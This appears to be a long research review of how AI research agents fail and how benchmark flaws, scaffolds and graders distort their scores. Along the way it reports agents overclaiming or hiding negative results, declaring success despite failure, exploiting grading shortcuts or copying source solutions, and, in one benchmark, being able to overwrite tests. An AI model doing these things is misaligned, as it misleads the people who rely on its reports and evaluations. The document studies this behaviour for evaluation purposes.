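Kirgis and colleagues then gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex, with the same time limit and budget. The new agent again ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. However, it found and used a real dataset that had shifted over time or place, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

If a quirk of OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the original failure, a run without either should have gone better. The repeat therefore counts against explanations that involve only one of them. It cannot show that the two runs failed for the same reason, and where spending is concerned they clearly did not. The original agent finished with 59% of its model budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Kirgis and colleagues count both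 as poor management of resources, and they partly blame the early overspending for the weak experiments in the repeat, which cannot explain the original agent's failure.

The sample is also small. The team carried out five runs, including two pilots that used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and all five fell short. Even if these were independent draws from a single population, five failures out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 55% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The pilots do allow a comparison between reasoning settings on the same model. Extended reasoning improved the writing and literature review, but the main failings remained.

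A more general objection is that these failings come from the agent's control software. A scaffold could track deadlines, keep instructions available and determine when to start again, or make the agent do these things. Before the experiment, the team asked twelve people whether a stronger scaffold could remedy a failure to make reasonable progress. Eight answered "maybe", three "yes" and one "no". The OpenClaw bug also supports the objection somewhat, because it reset the TabPFN run 14 times and the Personas run five times, and the agent lost accumulated context each time.

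Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs had very different numbers of resets but failed in the same ways. The agents could also have started over at any time by handing the problem to a subagent, a second copy of the model with an empty context, but they rarely did. After the pilots, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, with limited success. The model made sweeping changes based on single runs, much as the research agents had.

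The objection is more convincing for some failings than for others. Instruction drift and poor use of resources are the most likely to disappear under a better scaffold, since a few lines of ordinary code could reject a ten-page paper or prevent an agent from stopping early. Failures of judgement and creativity are more likely to reflect a deficit in the model, because such code could not choose a better dataset or come up with a new hypothesis. Fei and colleagues draw a similar distinction between failures that a system could catch and ideas that the agent never had.

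### One success in fifteen runs

In ResearchGym (Garikaparthi et al., February 2026), an agent gets a problem from a published paper, without the paper's solution, and tries to beat the strongest earlier method. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the earlier method in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and on average produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

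The successful run, on explaining predictions from time series, also beat the method that the benchmark had withheld, which came from a prominent paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. This one success refutes the claim that a network of this design cannot do the task at all, because at least one setting of the weights can. The problem on that task was reliability. If the 15 runs were independent, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, and the failures on the other four tasks don't show whether more attempts would have succeeded.

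Garikaparthi and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the failures. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help. A hint that described the central idea of the withheld method did not help either, since the agents still finished below the older methods. In a task on training simulated robots, one agent understood the hint, which was to generate artificial experience with a diffusion model, but its generator never produced any. Garikaparthi and colleagues infer that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than coming up with them.

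To test the third explanation, inadequate scaffolding, they tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. These completed 43.2% and 62.6% of the sub-tasks, well above 26.5%, but the models had changed along with the scaffolds, and the new agents had twice the time and money of the original runs. One of the Claude Code agents checked a training job's log at least six times in about an hour and a half, eight hours after the log had stopped growing. It noted that the time stamp hadn't changed, but assumed the output was buffered and kept waiting.

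The emphasis on execution conflicts with the two studies from August. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents handle the engineering almost unaided, and Fei and colleagues attribute fewer than one failure in twelve to engineering. Differences between the tasks may fully explain the conflict. But the August studies also used newer models. If those models are better at engineering, then a weakness that seemed fundamental in February was largely gone six months later, and a list of failures describes a generation of models more than it describes the transformer architecture.

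### Four attempts at a complete paper

The smallest of the four studies, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), describes four attempts to write machine-learning papers with a pipeline of six language-model agents, each responsible for a stage of research. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

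The successful project was also technically the simplest. It analysed how consistently language models respond to attempts to get around their safety rules, so the agents only had to collect responses and calculate statistics. The other three involved training complicated models. People chose the ideas and toned down some of the claims, so this paper was not wholly the agents' work.

Trehan and Chopra name six recurring failures: a preference for defaults from the training data, implementations that drift under pressure, loss of memory and context, declarations of success despite obvious failure, too little knowledge of the field, and weak scientific taste. In one case of drift, training kept running out of time, and the agents gradually replaced a planned search algorithm with a much simpler standard method. The preference for defaults is the failure most easily traced to the agents' own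 training. They kept returning to outdated software libraries even when their instructions named newer ones. The study covers only four attempts and has no controlled comparisons, so it can establish that these failures happen but not how often, or what would prevent them.

### Where the lists agree

The table compares the four lists. A match in substance means agents did much the same thing, while a match in name means similar labels cover different behaviour.

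| Theme | Fei and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Garikaparthi and colleagues | Trehan and Chopra | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw left in place | Review names a flaw, report stays the same | Agents answer criticism with caveats | Not listed | Not listed | Substance |
| Staying with a weak approach | Persisting on a dead-end path | No return to the search for ideas | Patching the first approach that runs | Not listed | Substance |
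| Loss of context | Goal drift | Instruction drift | Context-length limits | Memory and context degradation | Substance, except goal drift |
| Claims beyond the evidence | Overclaiming, hidden negative results | Broad conclusions from a few negative results | Committing to ideas without basic checks | Declaring success despite failure | Substance for the first and last columns, otherwise name |
| Poor use of resources | Stopping at the first difficulty | Money left over, or gone too soon | Expensive runs before basic checks | Not listed | Name |
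| Poor research judgement | Measures that miss the question | Small or hand-picked data | Changing several things at once | Weak taste in experimental design | Name |

"Drift" is the most misleading word in these lists because the papers use it for different failures. Kirgis and colleagues use it for agents that stop following their instructions. Trehan and Chopra use it for a method that gets simpler whenever something goes wrong. Fei and colleagues' example of goal drift is an agent that obtained a usable result, decided its measure was too crude, and spent the rest of its time building a better measure.

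The studies' findings on honesty also conflict. Fei and colleagues found overclaiming or concealed negative results in 78% of runs. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresented results but found that agents tended instead to abandon attractive claims and report negative findings in detail. Both studies included Opus 4.8, which overclaimed in 86 of its 100 runs for Fei and colleagues, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. The shadow evaluations gave it more time, repeated reviews and instructions to double-check subagents' work, any of which could have made it more careful. The studies' different definitions may also have contributed.

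Loss of context is the best-supported shared failure, since three teams saw it with different models and scaffolds. It seems to depend on the length of the run. In AutoResearchEval's four-hour runs, the judge found goal drift in only 7.8% and agents persisting on a dead-end path in 20.2%. The failure could come from how the model uses long texts or from the software that selects what to keep when the context window fills up.

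The lists are also not entirely independent. Fei and colleagues cite both the shadow evaluations and Trehan and Chopra's attempts. Their experts worked without a checklist, but the team knew what others had reported.

### What a human comparison group would show

Fei and colleagues often contrast agents with a human researcher, who would repair a broken comparison before publishing, but they did not give any of their tasks to people. ResearchGym compares agents with published human solutions, but the researchers who produced those solutions did not work under a limit of 12 hours and $10. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers in the shadow evaluations also spent far longer than six days and used much more computing power.

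A fair comparison for AutoResearchEval would give scientists the same prompt, tools and four hours, and give their files to the same judge without revealing who produced them. If the judge also found 16 failures per run in the scientists' work, most of the failures would come from the tasks, the time limit or the quota. If the scientists overclaimed as often as the agents but fixed the flaws they found, there would be much stronger evidence that the agents lack a loop of checking and revising. A small group would be enough. If the true human rate of unfixed flaws were 50%, 20 human runs would have about an 87% chance of detecting a difference from the agents' 82.5%.

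For the shadow evaluations, other researchers could spend six days on the same question, and the original authors could grade the researchers' and agents' papers without knowing which were which. This would show how harshly authors judge anyone who answers their question differently. Even a large gap in grades between people and agents would not reveal its cause, since people differ from language models in training and experience as well as in the design of their brains.

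Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Because the Personas paper is now public, a new model may have read the answer during training or could find it on the web. New models therefore need new, unpublished questions, but a better result on those could mean that the model is stronger or that the questions are easier. Running the older models on the same questions would distinguish these explanations.

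## Benchmarks re-examined over time

To learn whether the failures seen in transcripts persist, researchers have to test newer agents on the same benchmark and recheck the benchmark itself. CORE-Bench has an unusually full record of such retesting. Its top score rose from about a fifth of the tasks to all of them in under two years, and much of the rise did not come from better models.

### How CORE-Bench went from 21% to solved

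The best agent that Siegel and colleagues tested in September 2024 solved 21% of tasks at the hardest level of CORE-Bench. It used CORE-Agent, a scaffold they had adapted to the benchmark. In late November 2025, the Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which includes some of CORE-Bench's designers, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the same scaffold. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and got 78%. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The team described these results on 3 December in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

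The model stayed the same as its score rose from 42% to 95%. It had failed ten of the 45 tasks under Claude Code, and only two failures remained after the corrections. These involved an unresolved conflict between software packages and a failure to pick out the relevant result.

Most of the grading errors came from the rule for accepting answers close to the designers' three runs. It used the 95% prediction interval,

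mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs give accuracies of 0.809, 0.812 and 0.815, the interval runs from 0.797 to 0.827. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only in its last decimal place counts as wrong. This was the normal case, since only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied from run to run. Other questions were so loosely worded that the grader rejected a valid reading of them. One task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, so nobody could have solved it.

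These faults had been in the benchmark from the start. When the best agents solved one task in five, they often got stuck installing software, so a rule about decimal places rarely decided the outcome. Opus 4.5 reached the end of most tasks, often by a correct method that the designers had not foreseen. As agents improved, the benchmark's own faults caused a growing share of the remaining failures, eventually reaching eight in ten.

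The jump from 42% to 78% is harder to explain. The team suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weak models and hindered strong ones. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, scored higher under CORE-Agent (51%) than under Claude Code (42%).

### The follow-up of June 2026

Nadgir and colleagues then went through the whole benchmark, using a language model to search the records of agents' runs and checking by hand what it flagged. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were impossible, three had faulty or unclear questions, and one had an official answer that gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. Twenty tasks, including four of the 15 with errors, allowed shortcuts. In one, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot and could guess the label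 from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colours. In another, it could count rows in a table that came with the code.

Of the 45 tasks, 31 had faults. The team removed 16, repaired 15 and wrote ten new ones, leaving 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1. Scores stayed high, with Claude Opus 4.6 under CORE-Agent solving all 39 and several agents under Codex missing only one. The shortcuts had therefore not been the main reason for the earlier good results.

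Some models that scored low on the original *CORE-Bench Hard* also did much better on version 1.1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored at most 26.7% on the original leaderboard, but solved 84.6% of version 1.1 under Codex. Opus 4.5 under CORE-Agent rose from 42% to 82%, only eight points below the same model under Claude Code. Some of the shortfall that seemed in December to come from a poor scaffold may therefore have come from the tasks, the grading or the run settings.

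To test whether the high scores held in other fields, Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents, all under Codex, scored between 84% and 100%. The set is small, so each task accounts for about five percentage points, but there is no sign of a sharp drop outside the original disciplines.

The benchmark is still "solved" only in a narrow sense. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks come from CodeOcean, a site for runnable research code, and so favour papers that already reproduce. Siegel and colleagues also kept only code that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. Nadgir and colleagues therefore tried 20 papers from other sources, with GPT-5.4 and a human working together. In 19 of 25 sessions the agent did all the work after the initial setup, but the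 researchers had no verified answers to check its results against.

### What the remaining failures looked like

The team also sorted the 56 failures in 390 attempts at version 1.1, by three models under four scaffolds.

| Cause of failure | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time on repeated fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
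| Ran out of time on a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Software dependencies | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rounding or format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

If the models had fixed weaknesses that showed up everywhere, the columns would look more alike. Some of the contrast comes from different time limits, however. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other three scaffolds had 45 minutes, which helps explain why OpenCode ran out of time more often. Most of CORE-Agent's 26 failures also came from its runs with one model, GPT-5.4, which accounted for 19. Opus 4.5 accounted for the other seven, and Opus 4.6 had none.

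Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both solved each of the 39 tasks in version 1.1 under at least one scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve, but luck could produce the same result. If an agent using a single scaffold had a 0.82 probability of solving each task, and made three independent attempts at each, it would solve every task at least once about 80% of the time.

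Despite their high scores, the agents evidently could not tell whether they had completed a task. The team ran five agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. They passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

### MLE-bench: from 17% to 76%

MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and counts how often an agent would have won a medal. At launch, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 16.9% of attempts (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024). The agents shared several faults. They often failed to produce a valid submission although they had a tool for checking one, they started jobs that overloaded the machine, and they rarely considered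 how long their code would take to run. GPT-4o tended to stop early under two of the three scaffolds, sometimes within minutes, although it had 24 hours.

In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of the competitions when the agent had 24 hours and 76.0% when it had 48, with a valid submission in every competition. Each percentage comes from a single run, and the two results differ by four competitions.

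It is hard to say what drove the rise. Chen and colleagues list 14 earlier systems, scoring from 29.3% upwards, but do not treat the list as a controlled comparison because the systems differ in model, hardware and running time. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, add that few teams repeat their runs more than three times and that the margin between two systems can be smaller than the spread between runs of a single system. Based on their own matched tests, they credit the model more than elaborate scaffolds.

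The models may also still have the old faults, even if the scores no longer show them. In Pro² Agent, a supervising model checks the work every ten steps, and a monitoring program stops training runs that go wrong and data loading that stalls. Such an agent can meet its deadline even if its underlying model is still bad at planning its time.

Experience can help in a similar way. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, a system that stores skills from earlier work and reuses them. On the 22 easiest competitions, HASTE won medals in 40.9% on a first pass and 77.3% after building up its store of skills. Most of the first-pass failures were therefore fixed without changing the model, though some of what HASTE learned may be useful only for these competitions.

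The remaining failures are less random than they used to be. In 2024, o1-preview's medal rate doubled from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts instead of one. Chen and colleagues give *ScienceFlow* (2026) an average medal rate of 70.2%. It won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, and failed on almost the same 21 every time. If its failures had been random, it would have won a medal in at least one run on about 73.

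A limit in the model would produce that pattern, but so would a medal threshold that is nearly out of reach. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect score. Gold therefore requires exactly 1.0, and a submission that scored 0.99996 won no medal. It also found that one agent won gold medals at twice another's rate but beat a smaller share of the human entries on average. Pro² Agent won 57 medals in its 48-hour run, so at least three of ScienceFlow's 21 competitions are within reach of a current agent.

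### PaperBench, RE-Bench and time horizons

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires more than CORE-Bench because the agent has to write the code for a machine-learning paper from scratch. It breaks 20 papers down into 8,316 separate criteria, which the papers' authors helped develop. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Doctoral students in machine learning also fell well short of a full score. On three of the papers, the best of their three attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

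PaperBench's language-model grader can also put a ceiling on scores. When Starace and colleagues tested o1 as the judge, it agreed with human experts 84% of the time. If a judge wrongly failed 16% of the criteria a replication met and wrongly passed 16% of those it didn't, a perfect replication would score 84%, and one that met 10% of the criteria would score about 23%. Every sufficiently good model would then stall near 84% on any benchmark with that judge, which would look like a limit the models share.

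The closest thing to a recent result comes from a different benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), which covers several disciplines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under Codex earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. It did best at modelling (73%) and worst at validation (53%). Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. The papers and criteria are new, so 21% and 59% should not be read as a trend. Much of the gap between partial and complete work may also come from the multiplication of success rates seen in the surveys.

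RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, compared agents with human experts at several time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents shared a weakness in that they gained little from extra time.

METR later combined RE-Bench with other software tasks to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In July 2025, METR compared horizons across domains. They ranged from about 50 minutes to over 200 for software, mathematics contests and science questions, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. If models had reached a limit in computer use, growth there would level off, whatever the horizon's length,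 but horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups. If a horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 40 to 100 is a delay of about two years.

### How common faulty benchmarks are

CORE-Bench's problems are fairly typical of agentic benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including MLE-bench. The checklist's two main requirements are task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven fell short on outcome validity, and none came with a full account of its weaknesses.

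The team ran experiments to measure the damage in some of them.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary too little to catch wrong code | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Lenient matching and an unchecked language-model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
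| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o. In OSWorld's browser section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked. This matters because METR based its short time-horizon estimates for computer use partly on OSWorld.

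Shao and colleagues looked only for undeserved credit in their July 2026 audit, and found that the rate varied widely between benchmarks. In Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 67% of the passing runs they examined had relied on a shortcut or a grading fault, usually by finding the source paper and copying its solution. The rate was also 67% in AutoLab, but from only 36 runs. It was no higher than 22% in any other benchmark, and they found no cases in 139 runs of MLS-Bench Lite, which tests machine-learning research. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 cases, so the overall rate of 18% is a poor guide to a typical benchmark. For five of the benchmarks, they examined only runs that already looked suspicious, which may make those rates too high. The counts for Frontier Science may be too low, because in a test on that benchmark their automated judge missed about a quarter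 of the cases that people had identified.

Errors like those in CORE-Bench lower scores and shortcuts raise them, so the two can cancel out and leave a plausible total. For example, an agent that can really do 27 of 45 tasks might have six correct answers wrongly rejected by the grader and use shortcuts to pass six tasks it can't do. It would still score 60%, although the benchmark is wrong about 12 tasks. An analysis of which tasks the agent failed would then be badly off. Researchers could mistake an impossible task for an architectural limit, or think a real weakness had gone away when the agent had used a shortcut.

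### Which weaknesses went away

The table follows five weaknesses from the earliest record to the latest.

| Weakness | Earlier record | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid submissions | 17% of o1-preview's MLE-bench attempts, 2024 | None from Pro² Agent, November 2026 |
| Unresolved software dependencies | One of the commonest failures on CORE-Bench | 6 of 56 failures on version 1.1, all under OpenCode |
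| Stopping early | GPT-4o under two scaffolds, 2024 | Opus 4.8 stopped seven hours early with a rejected paper, August 2026 |
| Incomplete replications | 21% average score on PaperBench, 2025 | 14% of tasks fully reproduced on PaperBenchX, October 2026 |
| Poor sense of whether an answer is right | No comparable figure | No better than chance on CORE-Bench, June 2026 |

The weaknesses that faded were in getting software to run and putting files into the right form, where the agent gets an error message when something is wrong. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in tasks where the agent has to judge its own work. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw in their six-day runs, though five rows from different benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

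The rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench did not come from a new architecture, because the model was the same throughout. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether new architectures contributed to the longer rise since 2024, because most of the leading models are closed. DeepSeek does publish its designs. Its R1 model powered a system that won medals in 29.3% of MLE-bench competitions, and V3.2 powered that system's successor, which reached 56.4%. Between the two models, DeepSeek replaced full attention with a sparse version that needs less computation to process long texts. But the training, scaffold, hardware and time limit also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparse attention.

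Even without those details, one genuine success on a task that agents previously failed refutes the claim of an architectural limit on that task, as on ResearchGym, provided that the network belongs to the same class and runs in the same way. If the success needed only a new scaffold, as with most of Opus 4.5's early failures on CORE-Bench, it also refutes the claim that the old model had a deficit. If it needed a new model, the old one may well have had a deficit, which training may have removed. Someone who believes in the limit can still reply that the newer network belongs to a different class. The success also does not rule out a limit on longer or harder versions of the task.

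A failure that persists proves much less, because two years of models cover very few of the possible weights. The failure may also come from a flaw in the benchmark, as eight of Opus 4.5's last ten did. Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers supply a program that solves each task, to show that a solution exists. MLE-bench has similar evidence, because people won medals in the original competitions. However, they usually had weeks or months, while ScienceFlow had a day, so its persistent failures in 21 competitions could be due to the time limit as easily as to the model.

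## Experiments that vary the model, the scaffold and the grader

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after a change of scaffold and then a change in grading. Results from one model cannot show whether the new scaffold was better in general or only suited that model. Public leaderboards offer many other comparisons of a single model across scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5's scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6% with Codex. But these entries are separate submissions, which may differ in more than the scaffold.

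A crossed design avoids this problem. Researchers run every model under every scaffold, with the same tasks and budget, and ideally score every output with every grader. AutoResearchEval, by contrast, gave each of its eight models only one scaffold.

### Main effects and interactions

With a single grader, the score of model m under scaffold c splits into five parts:

S(m, c) = μ + α(m) + β(c) + γ(m, c) + ε.

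Here μ is the average over all pairings. The main effect of the model, α(m), is that model's average minus μ, and β(c) is the same quantity for the scaffold. The interaction γ(m, c) is the difference between the pairing's average and the sum of μ and those two effects. ε is the variation between runs of the same pairing, and separating it from the interaction requires repeated runs.

Four scores that Nadgir and colleagues obtained on CORE-Bench v1.1 make a crossing of the smallest possible size.

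| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100 | 51.3 | 75.65 |
| OpenCode | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.35 |
| Average | 91.05 | 67.95 | 79.5 |

The model effect is ±11.55, in favour of Opus 4.6, and the scaffold effect is ±3.85, in favour of OpenCode. Together, these effects predict a score of 79.5 + 11.55 − 3.85 = 87.2 for Opus 4.6 under CORE-Agent. It scored 100, so the interaction is +12.8. GPT-5.4 under OpenCode also scored 12.8 above its prediction, and the other two combinations scored 12.8 below theirs.

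The interaction between model and scaffold is the largest of the three effects. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 48.7 points under CORE-Agent but trails it by 2.5 under OpenCode. GPT-5.4 scores 84.6% under OpenCode, so someone who saw only the CORE-Agent scores could wrongly conclude that it is bad at reproducing research.

GPT-5.4 ran with medium reasoning effort under CORE-Agent and high effort under OpenCode, so its two scores differ in more than the scaffold. That probably matters little, since the same change under Codex raised its score only from 94.9% to 97.4%. A bigger concern is that there are only 39 tasks, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 51.3% runs from 36.2% to 66.1%. A rough calculation that treats the four runs as independent gives each effect a margin of about 6 points either way. The model effect and the interaction are larger than that, but the scaffold effect could be zero.

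The effects also depend on which models are in the table. If Opus 4.5, which scored 82.1% under both scaffolds, replaced Opus 4.6, the scaffold effect would more than double and the interaction would shrink, both to ±8.3.

GPT-5.4 may have worked so poorly with CORE-Agent because it often read its answer off a picture of a figure. In the run records, it did this 56% of the time under CORE-Agent, compared with 1% under Codex. Agents that read a figure after running the code cleanly were nearly always right, but those that did so after abandoning the code were right only about half the time. Opus 4.6 also read figures more often under CORE-Agent, but only 31% of the time. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold affects which ways of reaching an answer are available and the model determines how well the agent uses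 them.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers many more benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. But they report results for only one scaffold on six of the benchmarks, so a low score on those six could be due to the model or to its pairing with that scaffold.

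A scaffold built for the benchmark outscored a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which is mostly a main effect. Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, showed an interaction, in which the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these two scaffolds would favour one company's models.

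More benchmarks would not solve this, because the contributions of different scaffolds need not average to zero, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They accept two kinds of comparison as valid: testing all models with one disclosed scaffold, or testing every model with every scaffold. The first requires fewer runs, but its ranking holds only for that scaffold.

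Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one environment barrier, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software library it could not import. Barriers may have caused fewer failures than that, because an agent can meet a barrier and then fail for another reason. The figure is still high enough that a list of failed tasks is poor evidence of a deficit until somebody has read the logs.

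Some of the problems came from conflicting instructions. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are supposed to return an empty answer if they cannot find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader counted as wrong. In the same search, the team found that one of the official scaffolds for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench contained examples from the test itself, so they discarded that scaffold's results.

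More reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. A fair coin tossed 36 times has about a one-in-five chance of landing heads at least 21 times, so the result fits a small average effect better than a harmful one. It is still evidence against the simple explanation that these agents failed because they did not think for long enough.

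### Changing the scaffold and the grader together

The ComtradeBench study by Zhang and colleagues, from September 2026, varied the grader as well. The benchmark has an agent collect trade records from a simulated online service. The task requires fetching every page of results, retrying when the service fails temporarily, removing duplicates, dropping rows that contain totals, and submitting the cleaned records. In the original version, the scaffold did all of this and the model only supplied a few inputs, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

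The original grader would have missed most differences anyway. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's report on its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A submission with no records and a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1. Attaching a contradictory report to correct records lowered the score by 0.398, but inventing the records behind a tidy report did not lower it.

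Zhang and colleagues state two propositions about when a score is evidence about a model:

- If the scaffold makes every decision that matters and the grader checks only form and self-reports, all models that fill in the blanks equally well get the same score. Nothing about a model then follows from its score.
- If the model makes every decision that matters and the grader gives better work a higher score, any difference between two models' scores under the same conditions reflects a difference in what the models did.

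One experiment tested this by running each of seven models on a task with duplicate records, five times under the original scaffold and five times under a slim one that left every decision to the model. Both the original grader and a new one scored each attempt. The new grader compares the submitted records with the true set and gives a score of 1 for a perfect match.

| | Original grader | New grader |
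|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 0.987 for all seven models | 1 for all seven models |
| Slim scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.948; Claude Fable 5: 0.902; Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.781; GPT-5: 0.768; GPT-4o: 0.614; Llama 3.3 70B: 0.523; GPT-4o mini: 0 | 1 for GPT-5 and the three Claude models; 0.4 for GPT-4o; 0 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B |

Under the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data, so a better grader made no difference. The slim scaffold with the original grader produced different scores for the models, but the differences were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Claude Fable 5 although both did perfect work, and Llama scored 0.523 for submissions with nothing correct in them. The scores matched the quality of the work only when both the scaffold and the grader were changed. Four models still tied at the top because the task was easy for them, but average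 scores over five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Fable 5 to 0 for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B.

Leaving everything to the model also created an artefact, because the model now had to write out every record in its submission. When the scaffold did this instead, Llama collected about 83% of the records. On a sixth task, a full submission of 750 records would have needed about 40,000 tokens, but the models were allowed only 6,000 or 12,000. All six models that tried it scored below 0.13. In a results table, this would look like a limit shared by the models. The token allowance can't fully explain the low scores, since it permitted scores of up to 0.26 or 0.46, but Zhang and colleagues were right to leave the task out of their averages. Their second proposition does not guard against this kind of misreading, because it concerns differences between models, and here all six scored poorly.

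One of GPT-4o's failures shows that assigning blame can be hard even with a full transcript. In all 30 attempts at the duplicates task, it began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it then tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same request up to nine times, then submitted nothing. The model could solve the task, but the service's error message encouraged it to repeat the request, because the message included the same advice to retry as the one for a temporary fault.

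### The same audit on other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on the same 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, using each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. GPT-4o scored 0.667 under two of the scaffolds and 0.400 under another, called react, so changing the scaffold alone shifted its score by 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under a scaffold called act and came last under react.

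They present these figures only as estimates. A shift of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15, and none of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. They ran each pairing once, and when they repeated one, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer in every conversation, including those in which it was also the agent. The most consistent result is that react was the worst scaffold for all three models.

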